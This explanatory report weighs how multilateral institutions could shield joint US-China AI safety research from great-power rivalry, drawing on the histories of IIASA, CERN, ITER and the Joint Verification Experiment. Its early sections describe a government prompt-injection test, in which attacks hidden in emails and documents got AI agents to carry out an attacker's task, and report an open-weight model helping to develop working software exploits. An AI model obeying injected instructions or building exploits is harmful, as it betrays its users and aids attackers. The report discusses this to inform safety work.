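# Insulating AGI Safety Research from Great-Power Competition through Multilateral Institutions

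## The rivalry over advanced AI and the idea of shared safety research

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. American and Chinese companies lead the effort to build it, and both governments treat that lead as a matter of national power. Some researchers and officials have argued for some years that the two countries should still work with each other and with other countries on part of the research into making AGI safe, through an institution that their rivalry could not easily redirect or stop.

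AGI has no settled definition, and some policy writers avoid the term. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) prefer "advanced AI", meaning systems that are highly capable and general-purpose. That term is more practical for most purposes because it fits the best systems at any given time, and nobody has to decide whether one of them counts as AGI.

### Safety research, and why harm crosses borders

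Technical safety research is the scientific and engineering work of making AI systems reliable, controllable and hard to misuse, and of checking claims about them. Some of it resembles ordinary product testing. For example, an AI agent that handles someone's email may open a message containing an attacker's hidden instructions. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) describes one test of this risk, in which the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) built a simulated office, hid attacks in its emails, calendar entries and documents, and counted how often each agent carried out the attacker's task. Other researchers work on interpretability, studying a model's internal parameters to learn how it arrives at its answers. Others design ways for outsiders to confirm claims about a system, such as how much computing power was used to train it.

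Why should any of this concern a foreign government? Ho and colleagues point out that AI can already help people reinvent dangerous chemicals and find weak points in software, and that someone who gets such help in one country can use the result in another. Accidents travel too, once systems run things that matter. People can also use an AI product across a border, so a country with strict rules for its own companies remains exposed to what companies elsewhere release. (This isn't true of all AI harm. A biased hiring tool mostly hurts people where an employer uses it, and national law can deal with that.)

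The Beijing company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, the model CAISI assessed, in June 2026 with open weights, meaning that anyone can download its parameters, run it and modify it. CAISI found that it refused most openly malicious requests about hacking, but never refused in ten tasks that required it to develop working attacks on software. The refusals offer limited protection because someone who runs a private copy can remove them. CAISI's British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), also notes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that nobody can recall a model after its release. A hospital in Ohio therefore has some stake in how well a laboratory in Beijing understands safeguards, and Chinese hospitals have a similar stake in the American systems that people reach over the internet.

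### The competition in late 2026

American companies build the strongest AI systems. Every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States, according to an index that the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from many tests. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

US government tests in 2026 gave similar figures. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it evaluated in April, about eight months behind the frontier. It judged the Chinese model GLM-5.2 roughly equal to GPT-5.2, which the American company OpenAI had released six months earlier. On cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 matched a model only four months older.

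Then in October the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro. Franzen (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that it ranked above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on an index published by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. But China still trailed. By early December the model was 11 to 12 points below the best closed models (those whose parameters the developer keeps private) on the same index, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). UK AISI found it about as good at simulated cyberattacks as Claude Mythos 5, which the American company Anthropic had released in June and had since surpassed. So China's lag in 2026 looks like four to eight months, depending on the model and the task.

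The gap looks very small in other figures. Caixin Global (2026) reported that Stanford University's annual AI Index put the best American and Chinese models within 2.7% of each other. This figure and the estimates in months can both be right, because a difference in scores depends heavily on the test. In CAISI's results, GLM-5.2 scored 91% on a well-known set of graduate-level science questions, against 96% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On an unpublished test of rewriting programs in another computer language, it scored 42% against 78%. Scores can't differ much on a test that both sides have nearly mastered, so the estimates in months are probably the better guide to who is ahead and by how much.

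How the Chinese companies stay so close to their American rivals is disputed. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens, Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap*, reports that they make up for having less computing power with efficiency, while US agencies accuse six of them of distillation, which means training their systems on the outputs of stronger American models. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, separate what China has developed itself (its own chips, data and talent) from what it has obtained from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips and espionage. They ask how the gap would change if American companies slowed down, which today's lag in months can't settle. If much of China's progress comes from copying, an American slowdown would slow the Chinese companies too. Copying also matters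 for joint research, since each government will judge a shared laboratory partly by what the other might take from it.

American companies try to build the most advanced models with the best chips and mostly keep them closed, whereas Chinese companies seek wide adoption with cheaper, open ones. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), an Associated Press report from September, captures the mood before a planned meeting between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping. Trump had repeatedly said that the nation that leads on AI "wins". Washington accused China of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from American systems, and Beijing accused Washington of seeking a monopoly. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, argued in an essay that the United States should keep its chip restrictions and slow China down, but also that pacing AI worldwide would require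 China's cooperation. China's foreign ministry responded by complaining of fearmongering and confrontation. Yet Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, told a security conference in Beijing that same week that the need for cooperation on AI was growing.

### What the rivalry means for scientists

The competition first affects scientists through their access to hardware. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands restrict sales to China of advanced AI chips or the machines that make them. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) describes the American controls as an explicit effort to protect a national advantage in AI. A safety researcher in China who wants to repeat a large experiment needs the same scarce chips as a colleague building a product.

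Secrecy has a more lopsided effect. Anthropic and OpenAI both restrict access to their systems in China, so a scientist in Beijing may have no legitimate way even to query the strongest American models, while one in Boston can download GLM-5.2 and study its internals. CAISI did much the same for its assessment, downloading the parameters from a public website and running the model on its own servers. But the scientist in Boston can't study the internals of a closed American model either, unless its developer agrees. How much this limits safety research depends on the kind of research. Ho and colleagues observe that outsiders can develop many safety tests just by querying a model. Interpretability research requires the parameters, though an older and less sensitive model is often enough.

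Universities and governments may also expect an academic with a partner in a rival country to check that partner against sanctions lists, look for military links and consult the US list of export-controlled goods. Bucknall and colleagues find these procedures poorly suited to AI safety because few of them deal with the details of a particular technology. An academic can complete every check on a partner's identity and still have no guidance on whether the planned experiment would reveal sensitive information.

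Even so, American and Chinese researchers collaborate on AI more than those of any other pair of countries, according to Bucknall and colleagues. In AI safety, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most common home of Americans' foreign co-authors, and it remained so through 2022, the last year with complete data. But most American papers on AI safety have no foreign author, and the complete data stop before the latest and sharpest phase of the rivalry. Company research also used to span both countries. Microsoft opened a research laboratory in China in 1998, and in 2015 a team there introduced deep residual networks, a design that made much deeper neural networks practical. The two governments have worked together far less, and AI was not on the agenda of a meeting between their presidents until 2023.

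### Where the proposal came from

The proposal for shared safety research predates most of this rivalry. In 2018 the Foresight Institute, an American non-profit that promotes new technologies, held a meeting on AGI and the great powers, with participants from OpenAI, DeepMind, Google Brain and several universities and safety organisations. The resulting white paper, *Artificial General Intelligence*, by Duettmann, Afanasjeva and colleagues, describes a field that was still fairly open. It cites a 2017 survey that counted 45 projects aiming at AGI, many of which shared staff or worked together.

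The white paper mentions "a CERN for AI" only in passing. It lists CERN, the European particle physics laboratory that many states fund jointly, with ITER, the international fusion energy project, among cases in which attention to common benefits helped countries cooperate. It gives three reasons to doubt that the same appeal would be enough for AGI. Almost nobody wants nuclear war, whereas AI promises large profits. Satellites can spot enrichment plants and rocket sites, but dangerous AI work looks much like harmless AI work. And if small groups could one day build AGI cheaply, they would have little reason to join a coalition.

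The commercial incentive is plainly as strong as the workshop's participants feared. But Ho and colleagues were more hopeful about monitoring five years later, because training the most advanced systems had come to depend on very large amounts of computing power, and large data centres are hard to hide. The workshop's practical advice still seems sound. It was to begin early, on concrete matters with lower stakes, and so create precedents and working arrangements for harder cooperation later. Nobody at that point had designed a research institution to put this advice into practice.

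By 2023 comparisons of this sort had become common. In *Exploring institutions for global AI governance*, Ho (2023) mentions CERN alongside the international bodies for civil aviation and nuclear energy, and warns that AI will be unlike the technology behind any of them. The earlier calls for a large safety effort that Ho and colleagues cite include one for a "Manhattan Project for AI Safety". That name suggests a rather different model from "CERN for AI", because the Manhattan Project was a secret wartime programme to build a weapon before an enemy did, while CERN publishes its physics.

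What Ho and colleagues added was some order. They started from the jobs that an international body might do, and grouped these into four possible institutions:

- A Commission on Frontier AI would bring experts together to establish what science can say about the opportunities and risks, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does for the climate.
- An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set safety standards, help countries to apply them and perhaps monitor whether they comply.
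- A Frontier AI Collaborative would develop or buy access to leading AI systems and spread the benefits, especially to countries that the industry serves badly.
- An AI Safety Project would give leading researchers the computers, engineers and access to models that they need to work jointly on technical safety.

The AI Safety Project is the most relevant proposal here, but the paper that proposed it expressed doubts, warning that companies might withhold their models and that the project might draw safety experts away from where AI is built.

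### What counts as joint research

Joint research is easily confused with other kinds of international action on AI, and arguments about one are often used against another. A treaty that limits AI commits states to refrain from something. In November 2024, for example, the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. Although this was an agreement between leaders and not a full treaty, it shows that states can honour such a limit without sharing code. An inspection body checks whether states keep such promises. For AI, inspectors might visit large data centres, on the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency, and states may well fear that the inspectors will leave with secrets.

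Expert panels are closer to research, but they summarise other people's work. One IPCC assessment involved 234 scientists and drew on 14,000 papers, but the panel ran no experiments of its own. AI has had something similar since May 2024, when an international group published an interim scientific report on the safety of advanced AI. Thirty countries took part, including the United States and China.

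Joint research produces new knowledge, such as a better test, a way to detect a hidden fault, or a method for confirming how a company used its chips. It requires more daily contact than a treaty does and may require shared computers or models, but no participant has to give up building anything. Rivals could therefore start while they still disagree about limits, and some results might later make limits easier to check.

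Bucknall and colleagues also distinguish between two kinds of cooperation. In coordination, several parties acknowledge shared views or pursue agreed goals separately and in parallel, while in collaboration they pursue a goal jointly. Their example of coordination is the 2024 Seoul Ministerial Statement, in which ministers from 27 countries and the European Union affirmed common aims for AI but undertook no joint work. Their example of collaboration is an exercise in which the American and British AI safety institutes tested a model together. They admit that scholars don't agree on these terms, but the distinction is useful, if only because staffing a laboratory requires much more of a government than signing a statement.

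Their example of collaboration also involves two close allies, as does a more recent one. In July 2026, as CAISI (2026) reported, the same two institutes (both renamed by then) jointly assessed the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. Allies can evidently do joint technical work on AI safety quickly, even on a rival's system. It is much less clear whether the rivals could do such work together in a lasting institution, which research they could safely include, and whether the results would arrive in time to affect the systems either side is building.

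## What it means to insulate research from rivalry

A joint research institution would last only if disputes among its members could not easily disrupt its work. Insulation is the set of rules and resources that stop rivalry among the members from controlling or ending a research body's studies, hiring, funding and publications. Resources matter because it is harder for members to take away a computer already running in the researchers' building than to withhold one promised in a charter.

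One way to test insulation is to imagine a hostile event between the members, such as new sanctions or a spying scandal, and ask what would change in the laboratory over the next year. If the same people would still run the experiments they had planned and publish the results, the laboratory is insulated from that event, though it may not be insulated from others.

Frazier (2024) argues in *Prioritizing International AI Research, Not Regulation* that research on AI's risks needs stable funding, expertise and independence. A research body with rival members needs a more detailed list, because a government can interfere with each of these in several ways. Six protections address most of this interference. They cover the agenda, funding, staff, publication, computers and models, and a member's exit.

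### Agenda and money

A government in a technological race wants its researchers to help it win. Frazier gives the example of the National AI Research Resource, a proposed American pool of computers and data for academics. The task force that planned it wrote of maintaining "American dominance" in AI, and the resource's managers would have had to keep persuading Congress to pay for chips and staff. Frazier expected Congress to hold the researchers to that competitive aim even if that meant less work on risk. An international laboratory that got most of its money from one great power would probably face the same pressure.

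A charter can limit what a laboratory works on and divide voting power among its members. Under CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), the laboratory has "no concern with work for military requirements", and a new programme needs the approval of two-thirds of all member states. The *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2006) sets a stricter voting rule for the fusion project ITER. Its members must agree unanimously on the total budget and the choice of director-general, so each has a veto.

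Suppose an AI laboratory had 12 members, including the United States and China. Under CERN's rule, eight votes would approve a project, so a government that wanted to block it would need the support of four others. Under ITER's rule, either rival could hold up the whole budget alone. But a great power may refuse to join a body in which others can outvote it, so the better protected design may also be harder to set up.

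The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) places scientific organisations between governments and its research. Representatives of the United States, the Soviet Union and ten other countries signed its charter in 1972, but its members are scientific organisations. The National Academy of Sciences is the American member, and the National Natural Science Foundation is the Chinese one. Each member has one representative on the council, which chooses IIASA's subject areas. A diplomat who wants to redirect a study therefore has to go through scientists first, though China's foundation is a state agency.

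Funding is the simplest means of controlling research, because a parliament that approves the money every year can end the work in any year. CERN's council resets the scale of members' contributions every three years using national income figures, and it can require members to stay in a programme for a minimum period. ITER's members fixed their shares of the cost for the life of the agreement, initially 35 years, and only a unanimous council can change them.

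*Signals in the Noise* (2026), which proposes an international body to watch for signs that AI is escaping human control, adds a cap on the share of funding that any one funder or region may provide. The cap limits a funder's influence and the damage if it leaves, but it also means other members must pay more. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) calls for €35 billion over three years for a European "CERN for AI". If a body with that budget capped each funder at 20%, the United States and China could pay at most €14 billion between them, and the other members would have to provide at least €21 billion.

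Private gifts need a separate rule. IIASA's *Donations Policy* (2026) defines a donation as a contribution for which the donor expects nothing in return, not even scientific results.

### Staff and visas

Rivalry already restricts who can travel. In September 2026 China began imposing exit bans on citizens it considers a danger to its "industrial or technological security", according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). Chong Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore warned that officials could define the offences vaguely and adjust them easily. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report from later that month that leading AI specialists at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek had faced travel limits since the start of the year, and that the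 spouses and children of some executives now also needed permission, even for short trips. Such restrictions could prevent a Chinese expert from accepting an offer to work at a joint laboratory abroad.

The CERN and ITER treaties protect staff from government influence, but neither gives anyone a right to travel. Employees of either organisation may not seek or receive instructions from any government, and the member states promise not to influence them. At ITER this also covers staff on loan from a member. CERN's members must help scientists to move between countries, but each keeps its own laws on who may enter, live in or leave its territory.

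A host country outside the rival blocs could issue visas to researchers from both sides, but it couldn't make Beijing or Washington let them leave. ITER's field teams, which the organisation runs on each member's own territory, suggest a partial solution. If an AI laboratory did the same, a Chinese researcher could work at its Shanghai branch without an exit permit. However, Chinese police could reach the researcher and the branch's computers more easily there than in Geneva.

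### Results, machines and exit

A government that sees a useful result may want to classify it, or at least read it before its rival does. CERN's treaty requires the laboratory to publish its results or otherwise make them generally available. ITER may first take a reasonable time to secure patents and similar rights, and it must treat all members equally when it shares what it has learned. Neither treaty requires governments to share everything they already know. CERN's members, for example, may withhold any information whose release they think would harm their security.

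Full openness would be riskier for an AI laboratory than for a physics laboratory, since a paper on how to break a model's safeguards could help an attacker. The laboratory would therefore need some power to withhold results. Giving that power to a review board of its own scientists, with a published standard and a fixed time limit, would leave less room for rivalry than giving every member a right to object.

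ITER's charter would be little help in securing computers for an AI laboratory, because it doesn't require members to transfer equipment or technology against their own export controls. The laboratory would do better to install its computers before a dispute begins and to sign access terms with several developers. *Signals in the Noise* treats developers' computing power, models and seconded engineers as practically necessary, but calls for explicit agreements so that these contributions don't sway what the body studies or publishes. Copies of open-weight models also offer some security, since nobody can recall them.

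A member can influence a laboratory just by threatening to leave, because the director may avoid any project that could provoke the largest funder. Treaty terms can make leaving slow and expensive and give the other members time to replace the money, though no treaty can force a determined government to keep paying. CERN's founding members could not give notice for the first seven years, and ITER's could not for the first ten. A state that leaves ITER still owes its share of the construction costs, and its exit takes effect only at the end of the following financial year. ITER's withdrawal clause does not let Euratom, the European atomic energy community that hosts the project, leave.

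### What insulation is not

People most easily confuse insulation with neutrality. In *A Politically Neutral Hub for AI Research* (Diplomatic Courier, 2019), Sophie-Charlotte Fischer and Andreas Wenger proposed a hub for basic AI research in Switzerland. According to Swissinfo, CERN's founders chose the same country for its neutrality and accessibility. A neutral host helps with visas and trust, but a Swiss laboratory that bought all its chips from American suppliers would still be very exposed to American policy. Rivals don't always insist on a neutral host, since ITER is in France, an American ally, and its members include the United States, China and Russia. CFG's plan would welcome partnerships with "like-minded" countries outside the European Union, and a laboratory of that kind could give its scientists a lot of freedom while still belonging to one side.

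Secrecy keeps knowledge from outsiders, whereas an insulated laboratory would usually try to publish its research. The Manhattan Project, for example, was highly secret but not insulated from rivalry.

Political independence at home protects scientists from their own country's politicians. A national institute could be highly independent in this sense and still refuse to employ foreigners. Domestic politics can also end a project without any action by a foreign rival. In 1992 the US House of Representatives voted to halt funding for the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant particle accelerator. Frazier thinks members probably objected because CERN was working on a similar machine at nearly one-eighth of the cost. Multi-year contributions would also help protect against such decisions, but a ban on taking foreign instructions would not.

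Insulated research can still be connected to policy. Insulation limits who may steer the research, but anyone may read it. Frazier wants findings to inform regulation and regulators to fund work on the remaining questions. An insulated laboratory could take part in that cycle and accept questions from governments, provided that no government could dictate the answers.

### Why only some research

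The proposal covers only research whose results each side could accept the other using. It excludes a joint project to build the world's strongest model, because the rivals are competing for that very model and no charter could protect the project from their rivalry. In a *Nature* article that IIASA summarised, American and Chinese researchers suggested something similar for science in general. They asked colleagues to identify "safe zones", areas where cooperation is valuable and political tension does less harm. Not all AI safety research would qualify. Bucknall and colleagues point out that testing whether a model can help with biological or nuclear weapons may expose national secrets, and that a partner could hide a backdoor in infrastructure that both sides build.

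Even inside a safe zone, more insulation can mean less access to models. A company would rather show its newest model to people it can supervise. It would be very reluctant to send the parameters to a laboratory that employs scientists from both rival states, takes orders from neither and has a duty to publish. As Ho and colleagues note, it would fear that participants might copy the parameters, imitate the model by studying its outputs, or work out how to build another.

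The suggested remedies can weaken the insulation. Restricted membership might exclude the rival that the laboratory was meant to include. If the laboratory divides information into compartments, some of its scientists can't check their colleagues' work. Companies' safety researchers could hold second posts at the laboratory, which would keep it close to current practice, but they would still have to please their employers.

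Insulation may reduce influence in much the same way. A minister tends to trust advisers the ministry chose and can question, and may pay little attention to a distant laboratory that answers to a dozen governments. Frazier argues the opposite, that researchers' ties to industry can lead regulators and the public to doubt their findings, while a body with no trade or state secrets to guard can disclose its methods. Both points seem right, but for different audiences. A rival government can more easily believe an independent result, though a government is more likely to notice research done close to it. It probably makes sense to protect the agenda and publication firmly, accept weaker protection elsewhere, and favour questions that researchers can answer using older or open models.

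### Three test cases

Insulation fails partially when one protection fails but the laboratory can still do useful work that both sides trust. It fails totally when the work stops, one side takes control of it, or the other side no longer trusts it. The table rates three hypothetical events at a Swiss laboratory whose members include the United States and China and whose rules resemble those of CERN and ITER. "Strained" means that a protection still works but may soon fail.

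| Protection | A member bans chip exports to the host | An intelligence service gets a seconded researcher's notes | A joint safety method also makes models more capable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda | Strained | Holds | Strained |
| Money | Holds | Holds | Strained |
| Staff | Holds | Fails | Holds |
| Publication | Holds | Holds | Strained |
| Computers and models | Fails for new chips | Strained | Holds |
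| Exit | Holds | Strained | Strained |

Suppose Washington bans the sale of advanced chips to Switzerland because it fears that they will end up in China. This would not violate a charter like ITER's. The laboratory could keep running its existing machines and publishing papers, but its experiments would fall further behind commercial systems every year. It could avoid the ban by renting computing power inside the United States, but an American official could then cut it off with a single order. A stock of chips delivered at the start would be safer, as would a standing exemption in American export law.

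In the second case, an intelligence service asks a researcher on loan from its country for notes. The staff rules forbid both the request and handing over the notes, but they give little protection to someone whose family lives in that country and who will return there when the appointment ends. The damage depends on what the notes contain. If the laboratory works only on open models and publishes everything, the service gains a few months' head start on papers it could have read anyway. If the notes describe an unreleased American model, its developer will probably withdraw it, other developers may follow, and Washington will have a reason to leave. The same breach could therefore be a partial failure in one laboratory and a total failure in another, and a laboratory may be better protected by having few secrets than by any promise from its staff.

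In the third case, a joint team acting in good faith looks for a way to make models follow instructions more reliably and finds that its method also makes them better at programming. Such a side effect is a capability externality. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements to train a model and can improve its performance as well as its safety. The charter requires the laboratory to publish the method, but the government that is ahead may want it suppressed, while the one behind wants it released. Equal access wouldn't guarantee equal gains, since a method that needs a lot of computing power favours the country with more chips.

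If the laboratory publishes anyway, its rules have worked, but members may react by abandoning them. They could reduce their next contributions or demand a veto over future projects. A veto could turn a partial failure into a total one, because each government could then stop any experiment that seemed likely to help the other. Members could lower that risk by agreeing, before the experiments begin, on who will review such a discovery and how long publication may be delayed.

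## How earlier scientific institutions between rivals fared

Rival governments have jointly funded research several times since the 1950s, and some of the institutions they created went through crises much like the hypothetical ones at the Swiss laboratory. The closest precedent is the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) in Laxenburg, near Vienna, which opened in the middle of the Cold War with the United States and the Soviet Union as its two main funders. Its researchers practise systems analysis, using mathematical models to study large problems with many interacting parts, such as a continent's energy supply.

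### How IIASA began

McDonald (1998), in *Scientific Cooperation as a Bridge Across the Cold War Divide*, traces the idea to President Lyndon Johnson's White House in 1966. Officials there wanted to build "bridges" to the Soviet bloc, apparently hoping that contact would either soften Soviet power or make its break-up safer. Johnson gave the job to his former adviser McGeorge Bundy, who by then ran the Ford Foundation. Bundy's Soviet counterpart was Jermen Gvishiani, deputy head of the state committee for science and technology and son-in-law of the premier, Aleksei Kosygin. Both men negotiated in a personal capacity, but few people had better access to their leaders.

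East Germany was the most difficult problem, because the United States didn't recognise it as a state. In June 1968 the Soviets, Poles and East Germans stayed away from a planning meeting in England as tension rose over Berlin. This is why IIASA's members are scientific organisations: no government had to sign anything alongside East Germany. A participant's account, IIASA's *A systems analysis legacy spanning 50 years*, explains how this worked on the American side. The National Science Foundation (NSF), a government agency, gave the money to the National Academy of Sciences, which is not part of the government, and the academy joined the institute. In Moscow the same device kept the foreign ministry largely out of the talks. (A joint AI laboratory that wanted both Chinese and Taiwanese members would face a similar problem, and might solve it the same way.)

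The talks proved fairly robust. Soviet and allied troops entered Czechoslovakia two months after the failed meeting in England, and McDonald found no evident effect on the negotiations. But the talks were slow. The founders signed the charter only in October 1972, more than six years after the idea first came up, and the negotiators spent much of that time on the site and on who would control appointments. The Americans wanted London or Paris, and academics whom Bundy's team consulted ranked Vienna very low. Vienna won partly because Austria offered more money, and partly because France would have needed a treaty between governments to match Austria's tax privileges.

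The two great powers each agreed to pay a third of the planned $3 million budget, far more than a 20% cap on each funder would allow. The other ten members split the rest evenly, at $100,000 each. To balance this concentration, the draft charter of 1971 required three-quarters of the founders to consent to council decisions. Five of the 12 founders came from the Soviet bloc and seven from the West or Japan, so either side could block a decision, though in practice the council nearly always worked by consensus. An American became director and Gvishiani chaired the council.

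### What the researchers could study

Howard Raiffa, the first director, was a Harvard specialist in decision-making. He toured the members' capitals and collected project proposals. None had every member's support, so he chose a set that offered each member something. The founders had already agreed to avoid military and strategic subjects. As further precautions, Raiffa favoured long-range problems, which seemed less likely to provoke governments, and set up a group on mathematical methods that researchers could move to if a government interfered with the applied work.

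The council was cautious at first. In 1974 it turned down a summer exercise on the economics of deep-sea mining because diplomats were negotiating the Law of the Sea. Twenty years later it strongly supported research on ongoing negotiations over climate and population. The early caution probably helped the institute survive, but it kept researchers from studying the questions on which governments most needed advice.

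Members tried to control the institute in other ways, and Raiffa had to bargain over each. The Soviet bloc and Japan wanted to approve publications in advance but settled for a printed notice that the views were the authors' own. The Soviet member insisted on supplying the lists of candidates from which Raiffa could recruit, but dropped this restriction by the end of his three-year term. A Soviet deputy director had to countersign every cheque but was often in Moscow, so Raiffa paid urgent bills from a Ford Foundation fund, which the council always refilled.

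Equipment caused less trouble than it would for an AI laboratory. In 1970 Soviet negotiators hinted that they might require the United States to exempt the institute from its embargo on computer exports. The Americans ignored the hint, and the Soviets dropped the matter. Researchers could do useful systems analysis on modest computers, whereas a laboratory that studies large AI models can do little without advanced chips.

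Raiffa dealt with spying by making sure there was nothing to steal: the institute did no secret research, and he kept no confidential files and never locked his office. He also tolerated staff whose colleagues suspected them of being intelligence agents, which dismayed American officials. The lack of secrets limited what a spy could take, but it couldn't prevent a scandal. In 1981 a British magazine accused the institute's Soviet secretary, Arkady Belozerov, of involvement in espionage over North Sea oil. Belozerov denied it but resigned at once and went home. The story reached Washington just as the new Reagan administration was looking for ways to pressure Moscow.

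### Losing and regaining American money

The Reagan administration's budget for 1982 halved the funds of the NSF division that paid for IIASA, and the division decided to end its support for the institute. It gave as reasons other priorities, a lack of Soviet reciprocity and poor research. Congress restored the money, but the administration removed it again the following year, this time also citing national security. In March 1982 the president's science adviser, George Keyworth, told the National Academy of Sciences that the withdrawal was final because of Soviet "abuse of the Institute" and martial law in Poland. The academy had reviewed classified documents and wanted to stay, but without government money it left at the end of the year.

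American membership continued anyway. Raiffa and other former staff approached the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, a private learned society in Massachusetts, which took over as the American member on 1 January 1983. The change did not require a new treaty or an amendment to one; the councils of the two academies and of IIASA passed parallel resolutions. The American Academy raised $1.15 million from private sources that year, 57% of what it owed. The Soviet member paid $1.92 million, the same as its 1982 share.

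The charter made this rescue possible but did not guarantee it. Many Soviet officials saw no reason to pay if Washington would not, and the Soviet Union had already decided at a high level to leave. Gvishiani persuaded his new superior, Guri Marchuk, to oppose the decision, and Marchuk convinced Yuri Andropov, who ran the KGB and would soon lead the country. If Gvishiani had failed, the institute would have lost both of its main funders within about a year.

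The institute also lost some Western support. Britain's Royal Society withdrew, and British membership ended when its proposed successor couldn't find the money. French support began a long decline. From 1984 the US government would consider individual projects, but the National Security Council took until March 1987 to reject a $500,000 proposal submitted in October 1985. Later proposals did better, though each took 14 or 15 months to review. By 1987 the American member was paying about half of its dues, and the institute's council lowered the official contributions to match what members were actually paying.

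The United States rejoined the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) in 1990, when the Cold War was ending and President George H. W. Bush wanted research on climate change. His officials wouldn't pay ordinary dues, but offered money for research on global change and on the economies of former communist countries. These subjects became central to the institute's plan for the 1990s. Other members also wanted to work on global change, so it's hard to tell whether the money changed the agenda or just followed it. Full American funding resumed in 1992, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *International Institute of Applied Systems Analysis*, and the National Academies became the American member again in 2003.

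IIASA now lists the NSF, which pays the American contribution, as the member organisation. The National Academies still house the American committee, whose chair sits on the institute's council, according to IIASA's *United States of America*. Membership through the NSF offers less protection than the original arrangement, because a president can give orders to the NSF but not to a private academy. If the White House wanted to leave again, supporters would again have to find another organisation to take over.

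The institute itself has done well. IIASA's *From Cold War bridge to global mediator* (2026) reports that it has nearly 500 researchers from some 60 countries and a budget of €33 million a year. The same article credits a 1978 conference at Laxenburg with helping to prepare the way for the IPCC, and European negotiators later relied on the institute's model of air pollution. It also says IIASA "answers to no government". This somewhat overstates its independence, since the American and Chinese members are both state agencies, but no one side has ever controlled the council.

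### Three responses to the invasion of Ukraine

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 put three joint institutions under pressure, of which IIASA changed the least. After the invasion, IIASA noted that the Russian and Ukrainian academies of sciences were both members, and it still lists the Russian academy as one. Thirty-one Russians worked there between 2021 and 2025.

Twelve European states, none of them in the Soviet bloc, founded CERN. They moved fairly quickly, from a UNESCO resolution in 1950 to a convention that entered into force in 1954. Russia never became a full member, but it had observer status and, from 2019, a cooperation agreement under which physicists at Russian institutes worked on CERN's experiments. CERN has since ended most of its cooperation with Russia.

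In March 2022 CERN's council suspended Russia's observer status and barred new collaborations with Russian institutions, as Gizmodo reported. In a further statement, reproduced in Control Design's *CERN Council furthers response to Russian invasion of Ukraine*, the council condemned what some Russian institutes had said about the war, but put off deciding on the existing agreements until it had studied the consequences. According to Science|Business, it eventually decided to let the 2019 agreement expire. The agreement ended at the end of November 2024, and several hundred scientists at Russian institutes lost their access. CERN kept a separate agreement with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research, an intergovernmental laboratory in Dubna, near Moscow.

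The Russian physicists lost their places at CERN even though its charter excludes military work. The council was responding to a war and to their institutes' support for it, not to any change in their experiments.

Russia, by contrast, continued to participate in ITER. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev had backed a joint fusion project at their Geneva summit in 1985. The members signed the final agreement 21 years later, after the United States had left in the late 1990s and rejoined in 2003. The reactor was once due to start in 2016, but in 2024 ITER proposed starting research in 2034. Engineers had to repair faulty components and fit together parts from several continents, and the pandemic slowed them further. Rivalry between the members seems to have contributed much less to the delay.

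Russia kept its place at ITER but lost it at CERN, partly because its legal status differed. It is a full party to the ITER treaty, whereas at CERN it was a non-member whose agreement the council could let expire. ITER's dependence on Russian suppliers probably mattered too, since replacing them would have further delayed a project that was already late. Members supply most of their contributions as finished components so that each country's industry learns to make them. One of Russia's, a ring-shaped magnet several metres across, reached France in early 2023, a year after the invasion of Ukraine began.

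A joint AI laboratory could copy this by asking each rival for something the others would struggle to replace. But the same arrangement also makes a project slow and lets any member hold up the rest.

### Cooperation closer to weapons

American and Soviet scientists also worked together inside each other's nuclear test sites, in the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988. The two countries had agreed in 1974 to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, but the US had not ratified the treaty because many officials doubted that they could measure Soviet explosions accurately enough. The experiment was meant to settle whether they could. It is the nearest precedent for rivals developing verification together, though checking claims about AI requires quite different instruments.

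The United States and the Soviet Union each exploded a nuclear device underground while the other's scientists measured it. The American test took place in Nevada in August, and the Soviet test at Semipalatinsk, in what is now Kazakhstan, in September. The Americans preferred a method that used a cable buried near the device. The spreading shock wave crushes and shortens the cable, and scientists can work out the size of the explosion from how fast it shortens. Soviet experts put more trust in seismic measurements from a distance. The two sides could compare both methods on the same explosions. They signed new verification rules in June 1990, and the treaty came into force that December.

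The experiment took only about eight months to arrange after ministers announced it in December 1987. Neither side had to admit the other to a permanent institution or agree on a research agenda, and each received the same access that it gave. The experiment had almost no insulation from their rivalry, since the two governments controlled every step and either could have cancelled it. It worked because both leaders wanted that particular result. An experiment like this may be a better model than a laboratory for questions that scientists can answer in one or two trials.

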